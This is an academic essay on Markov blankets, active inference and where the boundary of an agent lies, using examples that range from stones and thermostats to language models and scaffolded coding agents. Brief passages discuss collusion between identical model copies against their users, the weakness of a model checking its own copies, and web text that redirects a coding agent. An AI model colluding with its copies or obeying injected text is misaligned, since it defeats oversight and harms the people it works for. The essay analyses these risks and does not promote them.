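A system that only updates beliefs is not yet an agent. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals by using a standard decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The decision-maker cannot see the state of the world directly, but receives signals about it and chooses actions that can change it. Each action brings a reward that depends on the state and the action. Solving the problem means choosing actions to get the most reward in the long run.

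A machine counts as solving one of these problems if its states pass the consistency test and its output in every state is the best action given the belief assigned to that state. The machine never receives the rewards, which, like the hidden states, exist only in the interpretation.

Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a problem from the operations researcher Edward Sondik. The machine stores one number, m, between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 whenever m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and after each action it updates m according to which of two signals it receives. The observer interprets m as the probability that the hidden world is in state 1 and not state 2. Action 1 costs 4 in state 1 and earns 4 in state 2. Action 2 costs nothing in state 1 and earns 3 in state 2. (Biehl and Virgo's table lists these as rewards with the signs reversed, but the machine's choices are optimal only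 if the listed numbers are costs.)

When m = 0, the machine takes action 1, which changes the world from state 2 to state 1 half the time. One of the two signals is then three times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. If that signal arrives, m moves to 0.25, the value Bayes's rule gives.

A machine that minimized only the next step's cost would switch actions at m = 0.2, where the two actions have the same immediate cost. This machine switches at 0.1188. Between these values, it takes action 2 despite the higher immediate cost, because action 2 leads to lower costs later. In this example, an observer can therefore measure the effect of looking ahead, but only after deciding what the costs are.

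The stone is also an awkward case for Biehl and Virgo's definition. It has only one course of action, so it always takes the best available action, whatever the goal. An observer can therefore interpret it as wanting warmth, cold or anything else. A similar difficulty arises for machines with more options. If every action earns the same reward in every state, then every action is optimal, and any machine with consistent beliefs solves the problem. The definition is useful for ruling out contradictory attributions of beliefs and goals, but it gives no reason to make the ones that remain.

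### What a good regulator must have

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that anything able to regulate a system well must be a model of it. However, their theorem covered only regulators that were not needlessly complicated. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every regulator, but it defines having a model differently.

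Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls to 20°C and off when it rises to 24°C. The goal is to keep the room between 19°C and 25°C. Once the system is running, the room is at 20 to 23°C whenever the heater is on and at 21 to 24°C whenever it is off. These combinations of heater state and temperature form a "regulating set". All of them meet the goal, and a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

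An observer can now read the thermostat's state as a belief. "On" means that the room is between 20 and 23°C, and "off" means that it is between 21 and 24°C. A perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature after each new reading. The thermostat keeps only its on or off state, and the definition allows it to discard the rest. Its belief is never false and always implies that the goal is met.

By the theorem, a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and that always imply its goal is met. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and the proof is for systems without randomness that change in discrete steps.

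The observer must still decide where the thermostat ends, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set to use, since there can be several. For example, the thermostat also stays within the goal if the room is at 19 to 24°C when the heater is on and at 20 to 25°C when it is off. With this larger set, the observer interprets the same thermostat as less certain about the room. Virgo and colleagues say that none of these choices seems to be an inherent property of the system, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

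They also acknowledge that their definitions treat agent and environment almost identically, and that the observer chooses which one to call the regulator. With small changes to the mathematics, an observer could interpret the room as having beliefs about the thermostat, so that a room at 20°C would be certain that the heater was on.

The theorem also covers trivial cases, such as a doorstop, which is much like the stone and achieves its goal just by existing. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief that the theorem assigns to it never changes, and the paper sees no need to take that belief seriously. It contrasts the doorstop with a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose beliefs change with every clue. The paper suggests that the relevant difference may be how "intertwined" a system is with its environment, but it does not yet offer a way to measure this.

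They also suggest that biology might favour some of the observer's choices over others. Perhaps the natural goal for a system is the set of states in which it still exists. That would give the observer less freedom, but it wouldn't exclude the stone, which would count as an excellent regulator of its own existence because it lasts through almost any weather.

### Things that have to make themselves

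The stone doesn't have to work to persist, because its atoms stay together unless something supplies the energy to pull them apart. A cell's parts are always breaking down, so the cell dies unless it keeps making the enzymes and membranes it needs to make more of them. Theorists call this organisational closure, and some regard it as the basis of agency.

*A Matter of Time* defends a view of this kind. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all hold steady, but a thermostat's target comes from whoever set it, whereas a cell's standard of success comes from the fact that it will fall apart if it fails. The paper separates four conditions that other writers often run together:

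- autonomy, when a system regenerates the structures it depends on
- goal-directedness, when it responds to disturbances in ways that favour its survival
- agency, when something inside it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with the environment before they arrive
- open-endedness, when it can change which features of the world matter to it

A stone doesn't reach the first of these, and a system that only regulates variables somebody else has specified falls short of agency.

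The paper also proposes several measures, including an index based on the structures that connect a system's sensing to its actions. The index is the share of these structures, weighted by their importance for survival, that the system maintains itself and that make a difference when disturbed. A robot with three equally important structures that could rebuild only one would score one third. A stone has no such structures, so the index is undefined for it.

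On this view, a Markov blanket is a "derived" modelling tool that researchers can use after they have found a self-maintaining system. *A Matter of Time* cites the philosopher Kathryn Nave's 2025 work to argue that free-energy descriptions alone cannot identify which systems produce their own boundaries. Such descriptions may fit pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms.

Defenders reply that active inference can model this kind of autonomy. Kirchhoff and colleagues, who conceded that coupled pendulums count as rudimentary agents, reserve autonomy for systems that can infer the results of actions they have not taken. They describe organisms as blankets within blankets that sustain one another. Friston and colleagues ask whether self-production might be a slow process of "blanket-building", but leave the question open. Such a model is easy to imagine, with slow variables for the membrane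 and faster ones for the chemistry that repairs it.

This reply shows that the two approaches are compatible. But in such a model, the modeller builds in the self-maintenance, which then produces the blanket. The critics still seem right that a blanket doesn't reveal self-maintenance to someone who hasn't already found it.

The heat-seeking missile is a problem for the self-maintenance view. Beni and Friston mention an argument that the missile's purposiveness is intrinsic and doesn't depend on what its designers consciously intended. The missile corrects its course when the target turns, and it destroys itself if it succeeds. A thing can therefore pursue an outcome, and endanger people, without maintaining itself. Self-maintenance may well be what makes something alive, and perhaps what gives it interests of its own. *A Matter of Time*, which is mainly about biological agency, leaves room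 for machines with externally assigned goals as a separate case. A strict test of self-maintenance would exclude all present-day software, whatever it does, because software depends on hardware and electricity that it does not produce.

The condition that matters for goals is a link between what a thing does and what its actions bring about. A stone has only one course open to it, while a missile has many and takes one that brings it closer to the target. Temporal thickness adds the ability to compare courses before taking any of them, as a person can. A Markov blanket helps to state the condition because it separates the variables that count as actions from those that count as observations, but it doesn't establish that the link exists. The most direct way to check is to change the circumstances and see whether the actions change to suit them.

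## A language model answering a prompt

A language model answering a single prompt should be a good case for testing whether Markov blankets can help identify agents in software. Anyone can change the model's circumstances by typing a different prompt, and its developer can look inside it while it responds.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe in detail how OpenAI's GPT-3 produces a token, and they say that later models largely build on the same design. One step involves five variables:

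- The context, c, is the text so far, cut into tokens. GPT-3 accepts up to 2,048 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,257.
- The weights, w, are the 175 billion numbers that training adjusted. They stay fixed while the model answers.
- The activations, h, are the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. A full context produces a table of 2,048 by 12,288 numbers, which 96 blocks of the network transform one after another.
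- The output probabilities, p, give each token in the vocabulary a chance of coming next.
- The sampled token, x, is the one that the software draws at random according to those chances.

For example, ChatGPT completes "Elephants don't play" with "chess", or occasionally "video games". Barandiaran and Almendros attribute "chess" partly to Rodney Brooks's famous robotics paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess".

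### When the weights are fixed

If the weights are fixed, the context determines the activations completely. Writing s for the rest of the world, it follows at once that

p(h, s | c) = p(h | c) × p(s | c)

The weather may have influenced what the user typed, and so affected the activations. But someone who knows the typed words learns nothing more about the weather from the activations. The context is therefore a Markov blanket for the activations.

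This result is nearly trivial, because anything that computes a fixed function of its input passes the same test. A calculator's key presses screen off its circuits from the world in the same way. The context would also screen off a lookup table that had one row of next-token probabilities for every possible context. For GPT-3, the table would need about 10⁹⁶²⁸ rows, so nobody could build it, but it would give the same answers as the network and have the same blanket.

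The table also meets the extra condition for inference, that different blanket states lead to different internal states, because each context selects its own row. Suppose the context is a long letter in cipher. The ciphertext may in principle leave only one plausible original message. Under the free energy principle, an internal state is interpreted as encoding whatever the blanket implies about the outside, so the row number would count as a nearly certain belief about what the letter says, although nothing in the table can decipher it. The table supports the claim in *A Matter of Time* that a Markov blanket alone is not enough for agency.

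A language model outputs probabilities, but this alone does not show that it has beliefs in the active inference sense. Those beliefs are about hidden causes, whereas the output probabilities are about the next token. In an online reply to the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, Tschantz distinguishes systems that output probabilities from systems whose internal states represent a probability distribution. Most active inference models are the second kind, but he thinks it is not obvious that language models are. A language model might well represent hidden causes internally, but having a Markov blanket is no evidence that it does.

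### When the weights are unknown

The weights came from training on text that people wrote about the world, so an observer who doesn't know the weights can still learn about the world from the activations after reading the context.

Suppose the observer has never heard of Brooks's paper and thinks there is a 10% chance that some well-known text connects elephants with chess. The model has a 90% chance of ranking "chess" first if such a text exists, and a 5% chance if not. When the observer sees that the model has ranked "chess" first, the probability that the text exists rises from 10% to 67% by Bayes's rule. The observer could not have learned this from the words "Elephants don't play", so the context no longer screens off the activations from the world.

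An observer who knew the weights could have worked out the ranking in advance, and would learn nothing from seeing it.

The weights are also a shared cause of the outputs in separate conversations, which makes those outputs statistically dependent. Before the observer sees any output, the chance that a given copy of the model ranks "chess" first is 13.5%. After seeing one copy do so, the observer can be certain that any other copy with the same weights and prompt will too, even if the two have never exchanged a message.

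Calculators behave in the same way. Given 2 + 3 × 4, a calculator that multiplies first shows 14, and one that works from left to right shows 20. For someone who doesn't know how the manufacturer wired the calculator, the display carries information about the manufacturer as well as about the keys pressed.

A modeller can restore the blanket by adding the weights to it. In active inference's four-way division, the weights would have to be sensory states, because external states influence them and they influence internal states. This is odd, because nearly everything the model has learned would then count as sensory. The modeller can instead count the weights as internal, but the blanket must then include everything that shaped them, such as the training text and the ratings that people gave the model's answers.

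| Treatment of the weights | Inside | What screens the inside off from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Activations | The context |
| Unknown, and not part of the inside | Activations | The context and the weights together |
| Unknown, and part of the inside | Activations and weights | The context and everything used in training |

This is not a problem on the instrumental reading. A developer debugging one answer can hold the weights fixed, but an auditor studying what the model learned in training cannot.

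A Markov blanket is meaningful only if someone decides which facts could have been different. A realist might answer that the weights should be treated as fixed because they have only one actual set of values. But by the same reasoning, the existence of Brooks's paper is fixed too, as is every other fact. Nothing would then vary, and every variable would be trivially independent of every other.

### The token comes back

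To write more than one token, the software adds the sampled token to the context and runs the network again. If the text becomes too long, something has to go. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes this as an operation that keeps only the last T tokens, where T is 1,024 for GPT-2-small, an earlier OpenAI model. With ⊕ for "followed by", a single step of the loop is

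c′ = last T tokens of (c ⊕ x)

Since the next token depends only on those T tokens, *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a language model as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The "state" here is the whole context window. (Software often stores some activations to save time, but with the weights fixed it could recompute them from the context, so they add no information.)

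With fixed weights, the model therefore passes two tests that the stream and the three rooms could not both pass. The current context screens off the current activations at any moment, and the complete record of contexts screens off the complete record of activations over a whole conversation. Unlike the last pool in the stream, the activations are fully determined by the current context.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison is good, but it raises a question about the notes, because when the hero reads one, he is both observing something and seeing the result of his own earlier action.

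### Is a token an action or a sensation?

In a strange particle, active states do not directly influence internal states. Friston and colleagues defined the term for systems that change continuously, but this condition extends easily to a system that changes in steps. There are at least two reasonable ways to apply it to a language model.

An engineer might call the sampled token the model's action. The token joins the context, and the network reads it directly at the next step, so an active state influences the internal states directly. The model is then an ordinary particle. (If the software samples at random, the action is also noisy, and the model doesn't even qualify as conservative, which a strange particle must be.)

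Another engineer might call the output probabilities the action and treat the sampler as part of the environment. The environment then draws a token and adds it to the context, where it counts as a sensation, like a word from the user. The output probabilities reach the activations only through the context. The sampler's noise is outside the model, so the model can be conservative as well. The model passes the wiring test for a strange particle and, if the other conditions hold, can be described as inferring its own actions.

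Both engineers are describing the same program running on the same computer. They disagree only about a label, but whether the model can count as a strange particle depends on that label.

Published descriptions of language models don't settle the matter:

- *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) treats each token as an action, which then joins a history that the model fully observes.
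- *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, makes the whole completion the action. It draws the boundary where the model generates text and counts everything that processes the output as environment. A sentence is then part of an action while the model writes it and part of the observed state at the next step.
- Tschantz describes the context window as a space that the model both observes and acts on.

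When an animal moves, its nervous system sends a copy of the command, called a "corollary discharge", to the areas that process sensation, so the animal can discount the effects of its own movement. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) write in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that even primitive organisms can use such signals to tell which events they caused.

A language model's basic loop has no separate copy of this kind. Chat software does mark which turns belong to the user and which to the model, but a developer can write words into the model's turn that the model never produced. One could therefore replace a sampled token with an unlikely one and check whether the network responds differently than to a token it generated. The result would at least depend on the network, whereas the engineer chooses whether to label a token "action" or "sensation".

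### The loop that was missing in 2023

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) call a model's outputs the "action states" of its blanket and point out that each output also becomes part of the model's own "sensory" state. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop from action to perception. They treat training as the counterpart of perception, because it adjusts the model to lower its error in predicting text, much as a brain is thought to lower its error in predicting sensations. They compare the model's input to the experience of a person who only ever overhears human conversations, which switch every few minutes to a different year, place and set of speakers.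 Such a person would have trouble telling fantasy from current affairs, and Kulveit and colleagues think the same difficulty explains some of the false statements that language models make.

They also argue that language models can act. People publish a model's text on web pages, carry out plans it wrote and feed its output into other software. The text can also change how people think about a subject. The models of 2023 mostly lacked a way to perceive these effects. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the training data included little of what a model had done in the meantime.

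Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close by three routes, each tighter than the one before:

- A model's published output ends up in the training text of its successor.
- Developers use conversations with a model to train later versions of it.
- A model learns continuously from its own outputs and the responses to them.

Developers have since built parts of this loop, though not quite as Kulveit and colleagues imagined. The fastest part doesn't change the weights. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the environment carries out each action the model requests and returns the result to the model's context, so the model can respond to it within the same task.

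The slower part runs through training. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of its models to generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning for training smaller ones. This resembles the route through published text, except that the developer does it deliberately. Developers also let models attempt problems and reinforce the better attempts. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, list continuous learning among the remaining challenges.

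Kulveit and colleagues expected that once developers closed the loop, letting a model perceive its effects, the model would learn to change the world to match its predictions. That follows if the model is still learning to reduce prediction error. When developers instead reinforce successful attempts, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, whether or not it was predictable. The resulting system may act more like an agent, but for a different reason than the one active inference gives.

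Looking for agency inside a boundary raises a further difficulty. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs*, an online essay that makes much the same argument as *Predictive Minds*, observes that the loop between an AI's actions and its perceptions closes in the outside world and is not an intrinsic property of the AI. Two copies with identical weights could therefore differ in whether they perceive the results of their actions, depending on whether a developer connected their output to anything.

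### Passive AI

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a deeper difference between language models and living things. Both have generative models, meaning models that can predict their own inputs. An organism has to keep itself alive, so its model must "capture and control the sensory consequences of action". The organism also constantly tests its model by intervening in the world. The paper argues that a language model learned its model passively and therefore lacks the basis for genuine understanding.

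Kulveit and colleagues replied to this argument that the difference may not be fundamental and could mostly disappear as the loop tightens. Pezzulo and two of his co-authors have since restated their position in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. They say that developers train current systems almost entirely by passive methods, "without intrinsic goals or agency", and that these systems cannot choose what to read or ignore and "have no intentions". They allow that, with enough varied data, a system might form effective internal representations without ever having acted. But they worry that a system that learns only from what humans have written may never get beyond it.

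Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues define "passive" training more carefully, as training on data that somebody else selects instead of data the learner gathers. They accept that a stage of interaction with the environment or with people can follow, but say it is typically much shorter.

They also give an example of ongoing internal activity, which a language model lacks because it has no activations between prompts. Researchers held a nematode worm still and recorded the activity of 109 of its neurons. Even with no movement to guide and no feedback from the world, the neural activity kept cycling through patterns that correspond to crawling forward, reversing and turning.

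The contrast is real, but "passive" here describes how a system learned, not what it does now. A person could learn chess entirely from books that a teacher chose and then play to win. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes an organism's observations as "purposefully solicited through action", which offers a test that applies to a running system. A language model starts with a prompt that somebody gives it, but when it asks the user which of two files to delete, it solicits its next observation, at least in form. It is harder to show that the question served a purpose of the model's own.

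### Agents that set their own norms

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not autonomous agents because they fail three conditions. An agent must produce and maintain itself, set its own norms and be the source of its interaction with the environment. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, because it produces and maintains itself and needs the sugar to keep doing so.

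On self-production, they point out that a language model's activity doesn't build or repair the model. They also find it hard to say whether the model is the numbers passing through the network, the network that transforms them, or the hardware underneath, which works the same way whatever it computes. This is the boundary problem again, and they reach it without mentioning Markov blankets.

On norms, they argue that a language model's standard of success comes from the error measure its developers chose. They also say that a model never "realises" it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it to look, although it can often find the mistake when asked. The second claim seems too strong, given their own account of newer "reasoning" models, which have planning and self-evaluation built in. They could reply that the habit of checking also came from the developers.

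They are more hesitant about the source of the interaction. A prompt starts the model, and its response then follows like a ball rolling downhill. But each token changes the context for the next, so the model can partly escape this course by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. They grant that this makes the model more of a source of its own behaviour, especially in software built for the purpose.

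They deny only that language models are *autonomous* agents, and acknowledge that people who define the mind by how it processes information can comfortably call them agents. Instead of purposes, they say, a language model has behaviour that is "purpose-structured", because the model learned from text that people wrote for reasons, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. They call such a model a "library-that-talks".

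*The Problem of Meaning* argues that the imperative to minimise expected free energy might serve as the missing intrinsic norm for an artificial agent. It also considers the objection that a model of autonomy need not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. This objection doesn't arise for an ordinary language model, because its developers never gave it an expected free energy to minimise. Anyone who wants to describe the model in these terms must first find its goal distribution.

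### Three candidates for the goal distribution

The simplest candidate for a language model's preferences is its token predictions, because the derivation from blankets counts whatever a thing typically senses as what it prefers. But a model that reads a grim hospital report may give a high probability to the patient's death, and that is little reason to say it wants the patient to die. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes a language model's predictions, which are driven by language statistics and the text so far, from an organism's. An organism's predictions must also meet the requirement that its future sensations stay within its normal range, and the organism acts to make those predictions come true.

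Even if we accept the predictions as goals, whether the model pursues them well depends on whether we place the sampler inside or outside the model. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we use these numbers as g. Drawing at random from them gives an expected surprise of 0.90 nats, while always choosing the most likely token gives 0.51. If the sampler is inside the model, the draw provides no information about the outside, so random sampling has the worse expected free energy. If the sampler is outside, its draw is a hidden state, and seeing the token provides 0.90 nats of information about it. Expected free energy subtracts this information from the expected surprise, so random sampling scores zero, which is better than 0.51.

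The second candidate is the set of preferences that developers add in later training. A common method rewards replies that people rate highly and penalises the model for moving too far from its original predictions. If the original model gives reply y the probability p₀(y), the reward is r(y) and the penalty has strength β, then the best possible result of this training is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

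Say the original model gives an evasive reply with probability 0.8 and a direct one with probability 0.2. If the direct reply earns 2 more units of reward and β is 1, training raises its probability to 0.65. This probability alone doesn't show that r is what the model wants. Another model might behave identically on this prompt because direct replies were that common in its training text, without any reward. If training had reached its best result, someone who also had the original version of the rewarded model could recover the reward by comparing the two versions. But that comparison uses the model's history, which isn't in the context.

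The third candidate is the goal of the character in the text. Suppose a user asks for a letter from a landlord who wants a tenant to leave. The letter's sentences serve that goal, so an observer who read only the letter would reasonably infer it. If the user then asks for the tenant's reply, the goal immediately reverses.

A phrase such as "by the end of the month" could serve all three candidate goals. It is likely in such a letter, it helps the user who asked for the letter, and it puts pressure on the tenant. With the weights fixed, the context screens off the activations whichever goal we attribute to the model, and this remains true when the text moves from the landlord's letter to the tenant's reply. So the blanket gives us no reason to prefer one goal to another.

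It is also possible that none of them belongs to the model. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people don't usually count systems as agents if they only predict and categorise. They say that humans still specify most of the final goals of the AI agents now in use, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. *The Missing Reward* (2025) uses the term "grounded-agency gap" for current AI's inability to form, evaluate and adapt its own objectives. To close the gap, it proposes using a language model as the world model inside a larger active inference system. The language model's predictions would then serve as beliefs about the world, and the surrounding system would provide the motivation.

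Prompts for which the candidate goals would lead to different words can help an investigator narrow them down. For example, the user could explain that the landlord's letter is for a class on tenants' rights and should be easy for students to refuse. If the model then writes a weak letter, it is following the user's goal over the landlord's. To separate later preferences from plain prediction, the investigator could ask about a popular misconception that most web pages repeat. A model that went by the most common text would repeat the misconception, so a correct answer would show that something else influenced its words.

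## A scaffolded agent with tools, memory and helpers

An investigator can probe a language model's goals by changing its prompt. In a scaffolded agent, software assembles the prompt from the user's request, the results of earlier actions and notes from earlier sessions, so the system itself produces part of the prompt. The investigator has to decide what counts as part of the system before investigating its goals.

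Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The parts are:

- a language model, which runs on a company's servers
- a control loop, an ordinary program that sends the model its context, carries out the commands the model requests and adds the results to the context
- a terminal, where those commands run
- a memory file, which the loop reads when a session starts and which the agent can add to
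- a helper agent, a second loop with its own context, which the first agent starts in order to write tests
- the developer, who can send messages and edit any of the files

### Four places to draw the line

There are at least four reasonable boundaries, each containing the one before.

| Boundary | Inside | Sensory variables | Active variables | A channel that would break the blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
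| Model call | Activations | The context | The completion | The company silently switches to another model |
| Running loop | Activations, context and the loop's settings | Messages, command output, text read from the memory file | Messages, commands, text written to the memory file | The developer rewrites the conversation history |
| Loop with memory | All of that and the memory file | Messages, command output | Messages, commands | The helper edits the memory file |
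| Whole team | Both loops, their memory and their messages to each other | The developer's messages, command output | Messages to the developer, commands | A colleague's program changes a file that the two agents share |

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* draws the boundary at the model call, so memory and helpers are part of the environment, even if a helper runs on the same weights. This suits the developers' purpose of training the model, because they train it on single pairs of context and completion, whether the loop built the context by adding a message, cutting old text or rewriting everything. The blanket fails if something other than the context affects the activations. For example, if the company sends calls to a smaller model at busy times, the activations carry information about demand that the context doesn't contain.

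*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses the boundary around the running loop, treating the model and its scaffold as one policy and leaving the tools outside. This makes agents easier to compare, because if they all have the same tools, any difference in performance must come from the model or the scaffold. A developer who rewrites an earlier message breaks this blanket, because the edit changes the loop's internal state without arriving as a message. The same edit doesn't break the blanket around the model call, where the history is part of the context and the edit is just another observation.

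Papers differ on whether a memory file belongs to the agent or its environment. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) gives the agent its own memory, with a rule for updating it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) counts changing a shared memory buffer as an action on the agent's external environment, like editing a software repository. Both are reasonable because the first describes private memory and the second describes shared memory. But a single file can start out private and become shared when a helper begins using it.

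A shared file is also a poor blanket, like the shared counter, because its history makes the agents that write to it dependent on each other. Recording who wrote each line solves the problem by splitting the file into one channel in each direction.

An investigator can repair the other breaks similarly, by adding the missing channel to the sensory variables. The log can include the developer's edits and the model's version number. But this only works for channels the investigator knows about.

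The boundary can also move during a task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) separates the model from two kinds of scaffolding, one general (such as a file system) and one that developers design for a particular family of environments. It also allows agents to build their own specialised tools as they work. If the coding agent writes a script to search the payment records and relies on it for the rest of the week, the script plays much the same role as Clark's notebook.

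Whether the goal is inside the system also depends on which boundary we draw. The developer's request is in the context, so it is a sensory state of the model call but an internal state of the running loop. If the agent copies the request into its memory file and the session ends, the goal is outside the running loop until the next session begins.

An investigator also can't safely test at one boundary and draw conclusions about another. Safety researchers often question a model and treat its answers as a guide to what an agent built on it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and argues against it, partly because a model in a scaffold receives much longer and more complicated inputs than a questionnaire gives it. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open. Still, scaffolding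 probably changes what an agent does in some cases, and not only how well it works.

### Copies that never communicate

If the main agent and its helper run on the same weights, their outputs are dependent, just as the outputs of the copies that completed the sentence about elephants were. This matters if the developer uses the helper to check the main agent's work.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has a blind spot for a certain kind of bug. Each copy of the model misses such a bug 90% of the time if the model has the blind spot, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The helper's overall chance of missing the bug is 26%, but this rises to 65% once the main agent has missed it. For someone who has tested the weights and knows whether the model has the blind spot, the helper's chance of missing the bug is either 90% or 10%, whether or not the main agent missed it.

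The two agents are therefore independent only given the weights and anything their contexts share. An investigator who leaves out the weights will find a connection between the agents and may look for a secret channel, or may merge them into one agent, as Zarncke's program would.

Copies can also cooperate because they are identical. Levine illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other player's source code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate in a single round without negotiating, and CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it. Each has to read the other's code, so they aren't completely isolated, but a log of messages sent during the game would be empty. Levine warns that programs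 this transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for.

### A process that stops and moves

The parts of a scaffolded agent are rarely all in one place. Here the loop runs on the developer's computer, and the model runs on whichever of the company's servers is free. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) notes that an agent may count as "running" even when it is using no processor and is only keeping its state and waiting for a chance to act. He adds that engineers need ways to save an agent's state and move it between machines.

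Suppose that on Friday evening the coding agent needs the developer's approval to run a risky command. The loop writes its context and the pending command to a file, and the machine shuts down. On Saturday the agent exists only as that file. On Monday a machine in another city loads the file, the developer approves the command, and the agent continues. No fixed set of chips contained the agent throughout.

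This looks like the problem of the grasshopper that moves from cell to cell, and Wentworth's answer partly works here. A modeller can define a variable as "the state of this task, wherever it is". But unlike a grasshopper, a task can be in two places at once. If two machines load the file on Monday, that definition fits two states, which start out identical and diverge as they receive different results. The modeller has to decide whether Friday's agent has become two agents or has ended and left two successors. Either choice is compatible with a blanket around each of Monday's processes.

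The pause also gives outsiders another way to change the agent's internal state, because they can edit the file on Saturday, when the agent can't sense anything.

Foster points out that an agent may start "child" agents that keep running after it stops, each with its own goal and accumulated context. A team can therefore outlast the agent that assembled it. For example, the main agent might fix the double charges and stop, while its helper continues to test the shop's website every night.

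### What computer scientists ask of an agent

Foster defines an agent by four components: a goal, a policy generator, a memory and an interface to the environment. The most important component is the policy generator, which produces a course of action while the system runs, using the goal, the memory and what the system observes. A fixed policy, by contrast, is a set of responses that somebody specified beforehand. The definition excludes a language model on its own, which has no lasting memory and doesn't pursue goals from one interaction to the next. It also excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the state of a cluster of computers with the state an engineer wants and applies known corrections when the two differ.

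Foster treats the distinction as a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended generators. That seems right, since the coding agent also has a fixed part. For example, its loop might always run the tests after an edit, whatever the model outputs.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, give two definitions of an agent for different purposes. The first defines an agent by what it does, as a system that pursues a goal through a continuing loop with its environment, in which it perceives, keeps track of its state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. The second describes how engineers build an agent based on a language model, as the model plus a "harness" that handles observations, context, control, actions, stored state and verification. They cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers substantially improved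 its results on a standard benchmark by changing the interface between the model and the computer, without changing the model.

A Markov blanket captures the interface well, with observations as sensory states and actions as active states. The internal states can include memory but don't have to, as the lookup table showed. The blanket doesn't distinguish a policy generator from a fixed policy, because the coding agent and the Kubernetes operator could manage the same computers through the same two channels and have the same blanket. A persistent loop requires influence to pass out through the active states and return through the sensory states, which the four-way division permits but doesn't guarantee.

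A Markov blanket leaves out the goal, and the two definitions disagree about where it belongs. Foster lists it as one of the agent's components. Guo and colleagues treat the goal and the environment as conditions of a particular run, not as internal components of the agent. On their view, searching inside the system might not reveal its goal.

Software agents also complicate the active inference account of goals, in which observations change an agent's beliefs but its preferences are usually fixed (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025, *As One and Many*). The coding agent reads the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page with the same model, and a sentence on the page can redirect it. Foster calls this "control-data ambiguity" and asks which observations have the authority to change an agent's goals. The developer's instructions and the web page are both sensory states, so the blanket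 doesn't distinguish instructions from information or attempts to manipulate the agent.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think that looking for agents among AI systems starts from the wrong category. They reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably means only living things. They call systems built on language models "agentic", meaning that these systems give an impression of autonomy and purpose. They argue that such systems transform large arrays of numbers, and that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics and may hide how the systems work. They also point out that formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats or even soap bubbles.

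Gardner and Baulin suspect that people divide systems into bounded objects, with separate parts for sensing, because that is how people see the world. They cite doubts about whether Markov blankets suit open systems whose boundaries are porous or short-lived. The coding agent supports their view, because its boundary depends on who draws it and can move within a single task.

Gardner and Baulin's complaint about vocabulary is less convincing. Someone who knows that the agent is trying to stop the double charges can predict that it will read the payment code and try something else if it can't open the file. Nobody could predict this from the arrays of numbers. They accept that the language of agency is a useful heuristic, and on the instrumental reading that is enough to justify using it. Using it doesn't commit anyone to thinking that the coding agent resembles an organism.

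### Can a team be an agent?

If the coding agent and its helper each count as agents, the pair might count as a third. Friston's followers have long allowed for this. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes "blankets of blankets", in which groups of states at one scale act as single units at a larger, slower scale. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) extends the idea to people and the collectives they form. In theory, any active inference agent could contain smaller agents and be part of a larger one.

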